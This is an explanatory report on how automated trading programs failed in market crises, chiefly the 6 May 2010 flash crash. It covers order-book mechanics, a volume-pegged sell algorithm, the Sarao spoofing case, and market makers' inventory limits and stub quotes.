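# What market crises revealed about hidden failures of automated trading agents

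## How automated markets work, and why normal days hide failures

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, bonds and other financial assets. A trading agent is a program that decides on or places orders without a person approving each one. Several times since 2007, such agents have run well for months or years, then done great damage within days or minutes once conditions changed. Investment funds that traded by mathematical model lost heavily in 2007. US share prices collapsed and rebounded in 36 minutes in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. In 2012, the programs of Knight Capital, an American broker, ran out of control. In March 2020, the market for Treasuries, which are US government bonds, nearly broke down.

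The word "agent" covers simple programs, such as one that sells a hundred shares a minute until it has sold them all, as well as artificial intelligence systems that learn their own strategies from data. Most of the agents in these crises were simple programs that followed rules people had written and could read. Their failures still stayed hidden, because the harm an agent does depends on the state of the market as well as on its code.

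### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through an order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). An order book is the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The highest price offered by a buyer is the bid price, the lowest price offered by a seller is the ask price, and the gap between them is the spread. A small example book from the paper shows what happens when somebody sells in a hurry.

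| Step | State of the book |
|---|---|
| Standing bids | 2 units at $1.50, 1 at $1.49, several at $1.48 |
| Ask price | $1.53, so the spread is 3 cents |
| A trader sells at once | 4 units |
| The seller receives | 2 × $1.50, 1 × $1.49 and 1 × $1.48, or $5.97 |
| Bid price afterwards | $1.48, so the spread is 5 cents |

The two-cent fall in the bid is the sale's price impact, the price change that a given amount of buying or selling causes. The price fell because the seller used up the best bids, not because news arrived or anyone changed their mind about what the asset was worth. How far it falls depends on how many bids are waiting. If the book had held a single unit at every cent from $1.50 down, the same sale would have left the bid at $1.46, doubling the impact to four cents.

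Liquidity is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much. Gould and colleagues use the economist Albert Kyle's division of it into tightness (how little it costs to buy and promptly sell again), depth (how large an order it takes to move the price) and resiliency (how fast the price recovers from a shock that carried no information). In the example, resiliency depends on how soon other traders post new bids at $1.50 and $1.49. If they do so within moments, the sale has no lasting effect on the price. Large investors count on this when they use execution algorithms, which are programs that split one large order into many small ones so that the book has time to refill between them.

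Traders add to the order book with limit orders, which name the worst price they will accept. A limit order that finds no match on arrival stays in the book as a resting order. A market order names no price and trades immediately against whatever is resting there, so the trader can't be sure what price they will get. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin that staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission updated in August 2026, gives the example of a customer who places a market order for 1,000 shares at $3.00, gets only 500 at that price, and pays more for the rest. The book can also thin out without any trades, because traders can cancel their resting orders. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) gives the general rule that limit orders raise liquidity, while market orders and cancellations lower it.

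A stop-loss order to sell becomes a market order when the price falls to a level the investor has chosen, called the stop price. The sale then takes place at whatever bids remain, which may be below the stop price. The investor can set a minimum price by using a stop-limit order instead, but then the sale may never happen.

### Who supplies the liquidity

A market maker is a trader who offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. One who buys at $1.50 and sells at $1.53 in the book above makes three cents a unit. The risk is that the price will drop while the market maker still holds the units, or that the sellers know something the market maker does not. A high-frequency trader is a firm whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold small positions briefly. *High Frequency Trading* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) notes that the term has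 no legal definition. Many high-frequency traders make money in much the same way as market makers.

Trading records for the E-mini give an unusually close look at both groups. The E-mini is a future, a contract whose value on a set date depends on the price of something else, in this case the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract stands for $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 in May 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) uses confidential records of every regular E-mini trade on 6 May 2010 and the three days before, including the account numbers on both sides. It identifies accounts that traded a lot but held only small positions. One test was that an account's position at the end of the day could not exceed 5% of the number of contracts it had traded. Only 195 accounts passed all the tests. The paper classes the 16 busiest as high-frequency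 traders, because a wide gap in activity separated the sixteenth from the seventeenth, and the other 179 as market makers.

On the three calm days, those 195 accounts made up about 45% of trading volume, though nearly 12,000 accounts were active each day. An order book is open to everyone, but a small group supplies many of the orders. *Enhancing the Resilience of the U.S. Treasury Market* (2022), a report by staff of five US authorities in the Inter-Agency Working Group for Treasury Market Surveillance, describes the same pattern more generally, with a subset of participants usually taking the other side of most trades even on platforms where anyone can trade with anyone.

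Trouble in one market usually spreads to others. An exchange-traded fund is a fund whose shares trade on an exchange all day, like those of a company. The best known, SPY, follows the S&P 500, as the E-mini future does. When the future becomes cheaper than the fund, arbitrage traders buy the future and sell either the fund or the individual shares in the index until the prices agree again. On most days this keeps prices consistent across markets, but when someone is selling large quantities of futures, the same trades spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

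### What stress means

Market stress can be measured by higher volatility (larger price swings), lower order-book depth, and orders that come mostly from one side. On the three days before the flash crash, the E-mini's daily high and low were on average 1.54% apart, according to Kirilenko and colleagues. On 6 May, the day of the crash, they were 9.82% apart, and the number of contracts traded roughly doubled, from 2.4 million to 5.1 million. Heavy trading on quiet days is often a sign that buyers are plentiful, but under stress it can equally mean that frightened traders are passing the same contracts around at falling prices.

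Market depth can fall quickly. In early April 2025, the US government announced higher tariffs than investors had expected. The DESK's *Eighty percent of liquidity disappeared from long bond future post 2 April* (2025), a trade press article, tracked the resting orders at the ten best prices on each side of the order book for futures on long-dated Treasuries. These orders were already low at about $500 million in the first minutes of trading on 7 April, and fell to between $250 million and $300 million by 9 April.

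Order book depth is a disputed measure of liquidity. CME Group's *Reassessing liquidity beyond order book depth* argues that a thin book can still serve traders well if market makers replace their quotes fast enough. CME runs the main US futures exchanges and has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point is fair. A seller cares about the price at the end of the sale, and quickly replaced quotes serve that purpose as well as a deep book. But such a market stays liquid only while the agents supplying the quotes keep replacing them, and a trader can't tell from the book how long they will.

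One-sided orders harm markets by unbalancing market makers' inventories. When sales and purchases arrive in about equal numbers, a market maker can buy from one customer and sell to the next within minutes, but when nearly everyone wants to sell, its inventory keeps growing. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a theoretical model by Huang and Wang, in which staying in the market all day costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity to absorb an unusually large imbalance. In the model, a big enough wave of selling then causes a crash even without bad news. Because market makers choose a capacity that suits normal days, the shortage appears only on unusual ones. The Working Group's staff describe something similar in Treasuries, where in several episodes traders needed more liquidity than the market could supply.

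These conditions also reinforce one another. Larger price swings make it riskier to leave orders standing, so traders withdraw them or post smaller ones. With fewer and smaller orders available, each sale moves the price further, which makes the swings larger still.

Spells of poor liquidity tend to be short. *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025* (Dyer and Fleming, 2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, tracked liquidity in the Treasury market using the bid-ask spread, order book depth and price impact. Liquidity worsened markedly after the April 2025 tariff announcement, improved quickly once the government partly reversed the tariff increases, and then stayed fairly stable until the data ended in February 2026.

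### Three kinds of hidden failure

Automated trading has a good record in normal conditions, and there is no reason to doubt it. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) finds that it has improved many measures of market quality on ordinary days, but also cites studies in which some types of automated trading made periods of unusual stress worse. Both findings can be true of the same program. This happens in three quite different ways, which call for different remedies.

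An *internal fault* is a mistake inside one agent that makes it do something its owner never intended. The standard example is the dormant code at Knight Capital. Large programs contain many instructions that run only when a particular message arrives or a particular setting changes. Until then, a faulty instruction has no effect, and the agent's orders and profits are the same as those of a program without the fault. Watching the agent trade for another year would not reveal the fault, but an engineer who read the code or deliberately triggered the unused part in a test might find it in an afternoon.

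A *misplaced rule* does exactly what its owner intended, but in conditions it was not intended for, so there is no bug to find. Every trading rule depends on assumptions about the market. The 2010 sell program, which set its pace by trading volume and ignored price, made sense only if high volume meant that the market could absorb more selling. A stop-loss order depends on there being bids near the stop price. Such assumptions hold on ordinary days, so those days never test the rule. Each good day still adds to the owner's confidence in the rule, though the evidence comes entirely from conditions in which it was never likely to fail.

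*Collective failure* requires several agents, each following a rule that would be reasonable on its own. It can happen in the order book from the beginning of this section. Suppose that three investors have stop-loss orders at $1.48, $1.46 and $1.44. The four-unit sale lowers the price to $1.48 and triggers the first stop. If that order is large enough to use up the bids down to $1.46, it triggers the second, which may in turn trigger the third. None of the investors has made an error, and any one of them, alone in the market, would have sold a little below the chosen price. If the original seller had made several small sales and waited for the book to refill between them, the price might never have reached $1.48 and nobody would have learned that the stops were there.

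Developers typically test a trading agent on recorded prices, which do not react to the agent's orders. The recordings also cannot include the trades of other firms that will be running similar programs next year. Live trading gives little more warning. The exchange shows E-mini traders the quantities available at the ten nearest prices on each side, but not who placed the orders, so a firm cannot tell from the order book whether its rivals hold the same position and will want to exit at the same time.

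The flash crash shows that a trading agent's own behaviour may give little sign of trouble. Kirilenko and colleagues plotted the combined holdings of the 16 high-frequency traders, minute by minute, for each of the four days. They remark that without the prices and dates, a reader could not tell which day was 6 May, the day of the crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), the later journal version, likewise reports that these firms' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. The researchers nonetheless conclude that the firms made the crash worse, because fast trading that does little harm in a calm market can deepen a fall already under way. If the analysis is right, a supervisor watching those firms' holdings for odd behaviour would not have found any. Outsiders can't check the analysis, since the records are confidential, and it covers only four days in one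 market.

Testing can miss rare regimes and latent behaviour. A rare regime is a set of conditions that an agent seldom or never met in testing or ordinary use. Whether a regime is rare depends on the agent. April 2025 was a rare regime for a program that had started in January, but not for one that had traded through earlier panics. Latent behaviour is something an agent would do under some conditions but has not yet been seen to do. Knight's dormant code is a clear example. The high-frequency traders of 2010 fit the term less well, because they behaved the same way in the crash as they had all week, though with a different effect.

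A Treasury trading agent launched in May 2025 would have had nine months of clean results by the following February. Market liquidity was fairly stable throughout that period, on Dyer and Fleming's measures, so the results would provide very little evidence of what the agent would do if conditions like those of April 2025 returned.

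## Selling by volume without regard to price: the 2010 flash crash

The program that sold into the flash crash of 6 May 2010 followed its instructions. A fund manager wanted to sell a fixed number of E-mini futures, chose a rule that tied the pace of selling to trading volume, and let the program run until it had sold them all. The sale would have taken more than two hours on a calm day, but it finished in about 20 minutes, while share prices collapsed and then recovered.

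The standard account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report released on 30 September 2010 by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of the report's summary. The staffs used trading records and interviews with trading firms. Their account of the E-mini also relies partly on early work by Kirilenko and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

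### The afternoon of 6 May

Well before the sale began, investors feared that Greece would default on its debts. At about 1 p.m. Eastern time, the euro began to fall sharply against the dollar and the yen. By 2:30 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, had lost about 2.5%. Resting buy orders in the E-mini order book had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion.

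At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The joint report does not name the company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company was selling the futures to hedge its large share portfolio, since a gain on them would offset part of its losses if share prices kept falling. It used an execution algorithm set to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

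| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% in four minutes; arbitrage traders buy it and sell shares, so SPY falls about 3% too |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls a further 1.7% in 15 seconds |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini reaches its low of 1,056, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes, with prices rising fast |
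| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

From 2:40 to 2:45 the contract lost 5.12%, falling fastest at the very end. Craig Donohue, then chief executive of CME Group, described the end of the fall to regulators that June. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010) reports that the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. The price fell the last six points in five milliseconds, on stop orders for some 400 contracts. Those orders were worth about $21 million in a market where investors trade over $100 billion a day, yet they moved the price by more than half a percent. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the book.

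An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trades for five seconds but still let traders enter, change and cancel orders. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, slightly above the low, and within three minutes the price had risen to 1,097. The trouble in individual shares lasted longer, and a few sold for a cent or for nearly $100,000.

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the market hit bottom, and it sold the other 40,000 during the rebound. Its average pace rose from about 2,700 contracts a minute before 2:45 to about 6,700 afterwards, because volume was still very high and the program set its pace by volume alone.

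According to the joint report, only two single-day selling programs in the E-mini had been as large or larger in the previous twelve months, and one of them was the same company's. For that earlier sale, its staff entered some orders by hand over the course of the day and used several algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

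The new rule would have looked safe in a test on recordings of the three days before the crash, because the program would have sold fairly slowly. Volume on those days averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the 405-minute session that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. At 9% of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken about two hours and twenty minutes to complete the order. On 6 May it sold about seven times faster because the market's volume was about seven times higher.

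### How the rule fed on its own sales

Some of that extra volume came from the program itself. Every contract it sold added to the volume that set its next sales, and so did every later trade when the first buyer resold the contract. First buyers often had to resell. The market makers and high-frequency traders whom Kirilenko and colleagues identified never held a combined net position of more than about 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could absorb less than a tenth of the order before they had to find other buyers.

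A small model shows how strong this feedback could be. It is an illustration and makes no attempt to reconstruct the day. Let s(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, V(t) the market's total volume in that minute, and p the program's target share. Let B be the volume that other people would trade anyway, and k the number of contracts that intermediaries resell among themselves for each contract the program sells. Then

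s(t) = p·V(t−1)

V(t) = B + (1 + k)·s(t)

and substituting the volume equation into the sales equation gives

s(t) = pB + p(1 + k)·s(t−1).

Each minute the program sells a fixed amount, pB, plus a fraction p(1 + k) of what it sold the minute before. If that fraction is below 1, each increase is smaller than the last, and sales level off at pB/(1 − p(1 + k)). If it is 1 or more, sales rise every minute until the order runs out.

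Take p = 0.09, as on 6 May, and suppose that other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute.

| Resales per contract sold (k) | Sales in minute 1 | Sales in minute 5 | Level at which sales settle | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 5 | 900 | 1,867 | 1,957 | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 900 | 3,686 | 9,000 | 16 minutes |

With no reselling, the program's own trades barely affect how fast it sells. Five resales per contract roughly double its pace. With nine, sales climb towards 9,000 contracts a minute, nearly as much as everyone else's independent trading, but the order is completed before sales reach that rate. At a little above ten resales per contract, sales would accelerate without limit until the order ran out. The program follows its 9% rule in all of these cases.

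The rule rests on the assumption that high volume means high liquidity. CME Group (2010) made the same assumption when it defended the sale the day after the joint report came out, saying that the orders were designed to "dynamically adapt to market liquidity" by targeting a percentage of volume. But volume measures trades that have already happened, and a seller needs to know how many buyers are left. On 6 May, trading surged while the value of resting buy orders in the E-mini fell from $2.65 billion at about 2:30 to $58 million a quarter of an hour later. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

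The company's earlier sale had protection against this feedback loop. Either of two safeguards would have broken it: a price limit, which stops a program once bids fall too far, or a timetable, which caps how much the program can sell in an hour, however busy the market becomes.

It is harder to say how much of the program's acceleration on 6 May came from its own resold contracts. The model holds B constant, but frightened investors were also selling, which would have sped the program up even if nobody had resold anything. It leaves out prices, and falling prices can attract bargain hunters as well as scare buyers away. The staffs hedged too, writing that the program raised its pace although the market had "arguably" not yet absorbed the orders it had already sent.

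### How much of the fall the sale explains

The joint report attributes the fall to the combined selling of the program, high-frequency traders and others in a market that was already weak, though headlines blamed the program. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", but he singled out the program's sale as the moment when the markets "went into shock".

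CME Group thought that even this account overstated the sale's role. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the company accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. Other traders also did not know how much it planned to sell.

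The figures are probably right, since CME has the records, though it also had a reason to present its market in a good light. But a low share of volume during the steepest fall doesn't show that the program was restricting its sales, because its rule would tend to produce a low share at that point. A program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume will always sell less than 9% of current volume when trading is speeding up. If volume rises by 80% from one minute to the next, the program's share is 5%.

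Total sales are also a poor measure of pressure on the price, because they count a contract again each time an intermediary resells it. The joint report gives a better measure, its figures for "fundamental" traders, roughly those who were building up or reducing a position instead of trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts, net, and fundamental buyers took only about 50,000. The program's 35,000 contracts made up over two-fifths of that net selling and exceeded the gap between fundamental selling and buying. Without them, the remaining fundamental sales would roughly match the purchases. The other investors might have behaved differently if the program had not been selling, but these figures make it hard to call its sale incidental.

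Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a different objection. It concluded from its analysis that the fund never sent an order that would trade immediately and only offered contracts for others to buy. If so, the fund was not using up the bids. Kirilenko and colleagues countered by citing the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen, who had trading data from the fund itself and found that about half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen's evidence is better on this point because public market data do not show who sent an order.

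Prices rebounded while the program was selling more than twice as fast as it had earlier. Of the facts CME cites, this is the hardest to reconcile with the official account that the sale pushed prices down.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, offer a possible answer based on the size of the sale. Economists have often assumed that selling 1% of a market's total value lowers prices by about 1%, which would make the effect of this sale 0.03%. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this badly underestimates the effect of large sales in very active markets. They estimate that events in the stock market as a whole follow one another about 225 times faster than in a typical less liquid share, so selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of such a share's daily volume every day for 225 days. Their formula for price impact, fitted to some 400,000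 orders in individual shares from 2001 to 2005, predicts that selling the 75,000 contracts would lower prices by 0.61%.

That is twenty times the conventional figure but only about an eighth of the actual fall of 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva explain the rest by the speed of the sale. Earlier sales of similar size had taken five or six hours, so the one on 6 May was about fifteen times faster. In a theoretical model they developed with a colleague, the temporary part of a sale's price impact grows in proportion to its speed. Other traders in the model take very rapid selling as a sign that terrible news is coming, and prices collapse at once. When no news arrives, prices recover, even if the seller has not finished. This would account for a rebound in the middle of the sale.

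Fifteen times 0.61% is about 9%, though, so the corrected prediction is far too high instead of far too low. The calculation shows that a sale of this size and speed could plausibly have caused a fall of this order, which many people had doubted, but it doesn't show that the sale did cause it. Kyle and Obizhaeva call this part of their discussion speculative. Kyle was also one of Kirilenko's co-authors.

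### When the markets came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen came to see the fund as a victim of the crash as well as a contributor to it. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), they argue that prices can crash when arbitrage between markets breaks down. Arbitrage traders normally also connect a seller of E-mini futures with buyers in the stock market. If those traders stop, the seller can sell only to buyers in the futures market, and the same order moves the price much further.

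That seems to have happened on 6 May. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that, at the worst moment, a trader could have bought the E-mini for over 1% less than others were bidding for SPY. On most days, arbitrage traders would compete for a far smaller gap. The fund sold most of its contracts in the minutes after the link had failed. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2% to 6% of the value of the sale.

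Menkveld and Yueshen date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause. By then the E-mini had been falling steeply for two minutes or more, so the broken link could have made the final plunge worse but could not have started the fall. They describe their evidence as suggestive.

It is also unclear why the link broke. In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin used finer data, which recorded changes in the E-mini order book to the millisecond, to measure how orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange, near New York, responded to price changes in Chicago. Until the pause, the response came after the usual seven or eight milliseconds. Signals were therefore still getting through when the arbitrage failed, so a communications fault between the cities is an unlikely cause. They guess that arbitrage traders ran into limits on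 their positions. A trader who keeps buying futures and selling shares in a falling market makes a paper profit on each pair of trades but builds up huge positions in both, and eventually the firm that guarantees the trades will not allow any more.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin also noticed that reports of SPY trades on the public data feed began arriving late around the time the crash started, and that prices began to rise shortly after the feed started labeling the late reports as delayed. Stale prices might have led traders to withdraw their orders, but the delays might equally have been caused by the frantic trading. The three researchers call their observations preliminary and tenuous. The staffs of the SEC and CFTC considered data delays in 2010 and did not think they were the primary cause of the crash.

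Fragmentation has stronger support as part of the explanation for why some securities fared so much worse than others. US shares trade on many competing exchanges, and Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, found that measures of how widely trading was scattered helped to explain the most extreme price moves. Fragmentation cannot explain why the E-mini future fell first, because the E-mini trades on only one exchange.

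Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin agree with the official account on the main question. They find that the unsettled market, the size of the fund's order and the way the fund carried it out are together enough to explain the crash. Their support matters because they analysed order-book records in more detail than earlier researchers had, and because they had set out to test a rival explanation.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

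That rival explanation appeared five years after the crash, when the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from London, of spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The CFTC filed its complaint on 17 April 2015, and it became public four days later, according to CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015). The Department of Justice brought criminal charges, and Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

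Sarao's program typically offered 600 contracts for sale at each of the fourth to seventh best prices, 2,400 in all, within the part of the E-mini order book that every trader can see. These orders were far enough from the market price that they were unlikely to be filled, and the program moved them as the price moved. Other traders would see what looked like many sellers. The government's theory was that this false impression pushed prices down and contributed materially to the crash.

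Neither the official report nor the study by Kirilenko and colleagues could have settled this, because both relied mainly on records of trades, which don't show orders that traders cancel before anyone accepts them. The exchange had the full record, and Donohue testified in June 2010 that its review had so far found no evidence of improper activity. When the charges became public, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and added that regulators had reached the same conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the joint report, which traces the first collapse in liquidity to the E-mini.

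Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested the government's theory against the order book. They found that the surplus of sell orders was far above its usual level in the half hour before the crash. The surplus lay deep in the book, around the prices where Sarao's program placed its orders, while the orders nearest the market price were fairly balanced. But the book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May without a crash.

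To test whether such a surplus predicts falling prices, they then compared the balance of orders in each five-second interval with the price change in the next, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at the fourth to seventh best prices was associated with a fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The E-mini fell by about 500 basis points in the crash. A model that allowed the effects to build up over two minutes gave a fall of no more than about 0.02 basis points. Much of the statistical significance of even these effects came from the day of the crash. The data would look the same if Sarao's program happened to be busy on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

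The result makes it very unlikely that the fake orders pushed prices down by their ordinary effect. It is weaker evidence against an extraordinary effect on 6 May, because the average covers 33 other days and is a poor guide to how trading programs behave when buyers are already leaving. Tests on calm days would have been a poor guide to the fund's own program for much the same reason. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin accept that some programs may have been watching the deeper prices for a surplus of sellers and may have helped to drive other traders out of the market when they found one. To check this, researchers would need the rules those programs followed, which the firms that ran them have not made public.

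## Market makers that turn sellers or stop quoting

Many of the contracts that the fund sold on 6 May 2010 went first to traders who did not want to keep them. With nearly everyone selling that afternoon, some market makers joined the sellers and others stopped quoting.

### How a market-making program limits its holdings

The owner of a market-making program normally sets an inventory limit, the largest position the program may hold. A hypothetical program with three rules illustrates the effects of such a limit.

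1. With no contracts in hand, the program bids $99.99 and offers at $100.01.
2. For each contract it holds, it lowers both quotes by a cent. The lower offer tempts buyers, and the lower bid puts sellers off.
3. When it holds five contracts, it cancels its quotes, sells four contracts at once to the best bids it can find, and stays out of the market for a minute.

Suppose that other traders are bidding for one contract at $99.94, one at $99.93 and so on down, a cent apart.

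If buyers and sellers take turns, the program keeps the price steady, no matter how many orders arrive. When a seller arrives, the program buys a contract at $99.99 and lowers its offer to $100.00. A buyer then buys the contract at $100.00, and the quotes go back to where they started. The program makes a cent, and the seller gets five cents more than anyone else was bidding.

Now let five customers sell in a row.

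| Event | Program's trade | Contracts it then holds | Best bid afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | Buys at $99.99 | 1 | $99.98 |
| Second sale | Buys at $99.98 | 2 | $99.97 |
| Third sale | Buys at $99.97 | 3 | $99.96 |
| Fourth sale | Buys at $99.96 | 4 | $99.95 |
| Fifth sale | Buys at $99.95 | 5 | $99.94 |
| Program reaches its limit | Sells at $99.94, $99.93, $99.92 and $99.91 | 1 | $99.90 |

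The last four cents of the fall come after the customers have finished selling. Without the program, their five sales would have used up the other traders' bids and left the best remaining bid at $99.89. The program therefore delayed part of the fall and made it happen all at once, but did not make the total fall larger. The sudden drop is harmful mainly because others react to it. It can trigger stop-loss orders, and it may push other programs past their own limits.

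If the bids from $99.94 to $99.91 belong to a second program with the same rules and slightly lower quotes, that program now holds four contracts. When it buys a fifth from a customer, it also sells four. By then 14 contracts have traded, although customers have sold only six.

Real programs are more refined, but some work on the same principle. The *Joint Staff Report* (U.S. Treasury, 2015), in which staff of five US agencies examined a disturbance in the Treasury market, describes the reverse case in a rising market. Buyers keep taking the market maker's offers until it has sold far more than it owns, and it may then buy at the market price to reduce its exposure.

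### What the fast traders did in the E-mini

The E-mini records show how far real traders followed this pattern. Kirilenko and colleagues classified high-frequency traders and market makers by how they traded on the three days before the crash, so an account that traded differently on 6 May stayed in the same group. They reclassified all other accounts each day.

| Group | Definition | Accounts on 6 May | Net purchases while prices fell (contracts) |
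|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | Net sales of at least 15% of the account's own volume that day | 1,276 | −83,599 |
| Fundamental buyers | Net purchases of at least 15% | 1,263 | 49,665 |
| Opportunistic traders | Accounts outside the other groups, including arbitrage traders | 5,808 | 31,446 |
| High-frequency traders, market makers and small traders | Small traders dealt in fewer than 10 contracts that day | 7,075 | About 2,500 |

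The last figure is calculated by subtraction, since every contract sold has a buyer. It shows that the intermediaries kept little of what was sold. The high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. Fundamental investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought in those 13 minutes, and opportunistic traders bought nearly all of the difference. Many opportunistic traders could hold larger positions because they were probably selling shares against the futures.

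The researchers measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second, first on the calm days and then during the crash, to see whether the intermediaries changed how they traded. In the 2014 version of the paper, the calm-day figures show that when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible change, high-frequency traders bought about 32 more contracts that second than in a second when the price didn't move. Market makers sold about 14 more. The market makers were therefore trading against price changes, as the invented program does until it reaches its limit, while the high-frequency traders were trading with them.

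Kirilenko and colleagues explain the difference with an example. Suppose only 100 contracts remain at the best bid of 1,000.00 index points and more sellers are on the way. Fast programs sell 100 contracts to the remaining bidders, then immediately bid for 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy back a quarter of a point lower and make $1,250 between them. The slower traders who bought from them did so just before the price fell.

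The records fit this account. On the calm days, high-frequency traders did about 34% of the selling into standing bids overall, but 55% of it in the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped. The figures for buying before a rise are almost the same. In a quiet market, this trading makes a price change that was about to happen anyway come a few milliseconds sooner.

The tests detected no change in the fast firms' trading pattern during the fall on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did change. The time the market makers took to work off half their inventory also fell from about 175 seconds to 90.

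But the fast firms' inventories did fill up. They bought about 3,000 contracts in the first ten minutes of the crash, then sold about 2,000 at the market price shortly before the exchange paused trading. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, when the price was falling fastest, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, while their combined position changed by only 200. They were largely selling to one another, which the researchers call a "hot potato" effect.

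The 2014 version concludes that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The evidence that they did not cause it is strong. The surplus of selling came from investors with positions to unload, and it was more than eight times the largest position high-frequency traders held on any of the four days. They could not have absorbed it without abandoning their normal way of trading, and the data show no sign that they set off the selling.

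The researchers argue that fast firms routinely make market making costlier for slower traders, who respond by holding smaller inventories. They could not measure that cost because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results appeared. On the day of the crash, the fast firms also took a smaller part than usual in the trades that used up the last bids. Their share of selling in the last 100 contracts before a price drop fell from 55% to 39%, while the opportunistic traders' share rose from 21% to 34%.

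The finding that the fast firms' behaviour stayed the same has a limitation. The test covers the whole fall, which lasted 808 seconds, but the most intense reselling took up only the last 15, so the test could easily miss a change confined to those seconds. The same study found that trading volume per contract of net position was extremely high compared with the previous three days. The firms probably kept the same rules, and those rules produced far more reselling once so many of the available buyers were other fast traders.

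### Pauses and placeholder quotes in individual shares

The five-second pause ended the fall in the E-mini, but the trouble in individual shares and exchange-traded funds was then getting worse. The joint report by SEC and CFTC staff calls this a second liquidity crisis. Many market makers in shares had stopped trading, and this, rather than reselling, caused the second crisis.

The market makers' programs automatically paused trading when prices moved beyond set thresholds. A 10% drop within a few minutes may be real or may come from a faulty data feed, and a program that quotes on false prices can lose a lot of money very quickly. Pausing until a person has checked the screen is a sensible precaution. On ordinary days, the owners had no reason to worry about these pauses, because they were rare and other firms could easily fill the gap.

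On 6 May, many firms' programs paused at about the same time because they were all monitoring the same falling prices. Many of the people deciding whether to resume told the joint report's investigators that they suspected bad data. They also feared that the exchanges would later cancel some trades. If a firm had bought a share cheaply and sold something else to offset the risk, cancelling the purchase would leave it with only the sale, and possibly a loss. Some firms returned with wider spreads or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but could handle only a few securities at once.

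Large trading firms usually fill many small investors' brokerage orders themselves instead of sending them to an exchange. That afternoon they sent most of these orders to exchanges, so more sell orders arrived there just as bids were disappearing.

The orders there often met placeholder quotes, known as stub quotes. Market makers in shares had to show a bid and an offer at all times, but the rules did not require the prices to be realistic. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by bidding a cent and offering at $100,000. On a normal day nobody would notice, because hundreds of better-priced orders were ahead of these quotes.

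Suppose a share has been trading at $40 and the last serious bidder withdraws. An investor's market order to sell 100 shares then goes to the best bid left in the book. If that bid is a market maker's one-cent placeholder, the investor receives $1 instead of about $4,000. The exchange followed its rules when it matched the orders, and so did the market maker when it posted the quote.

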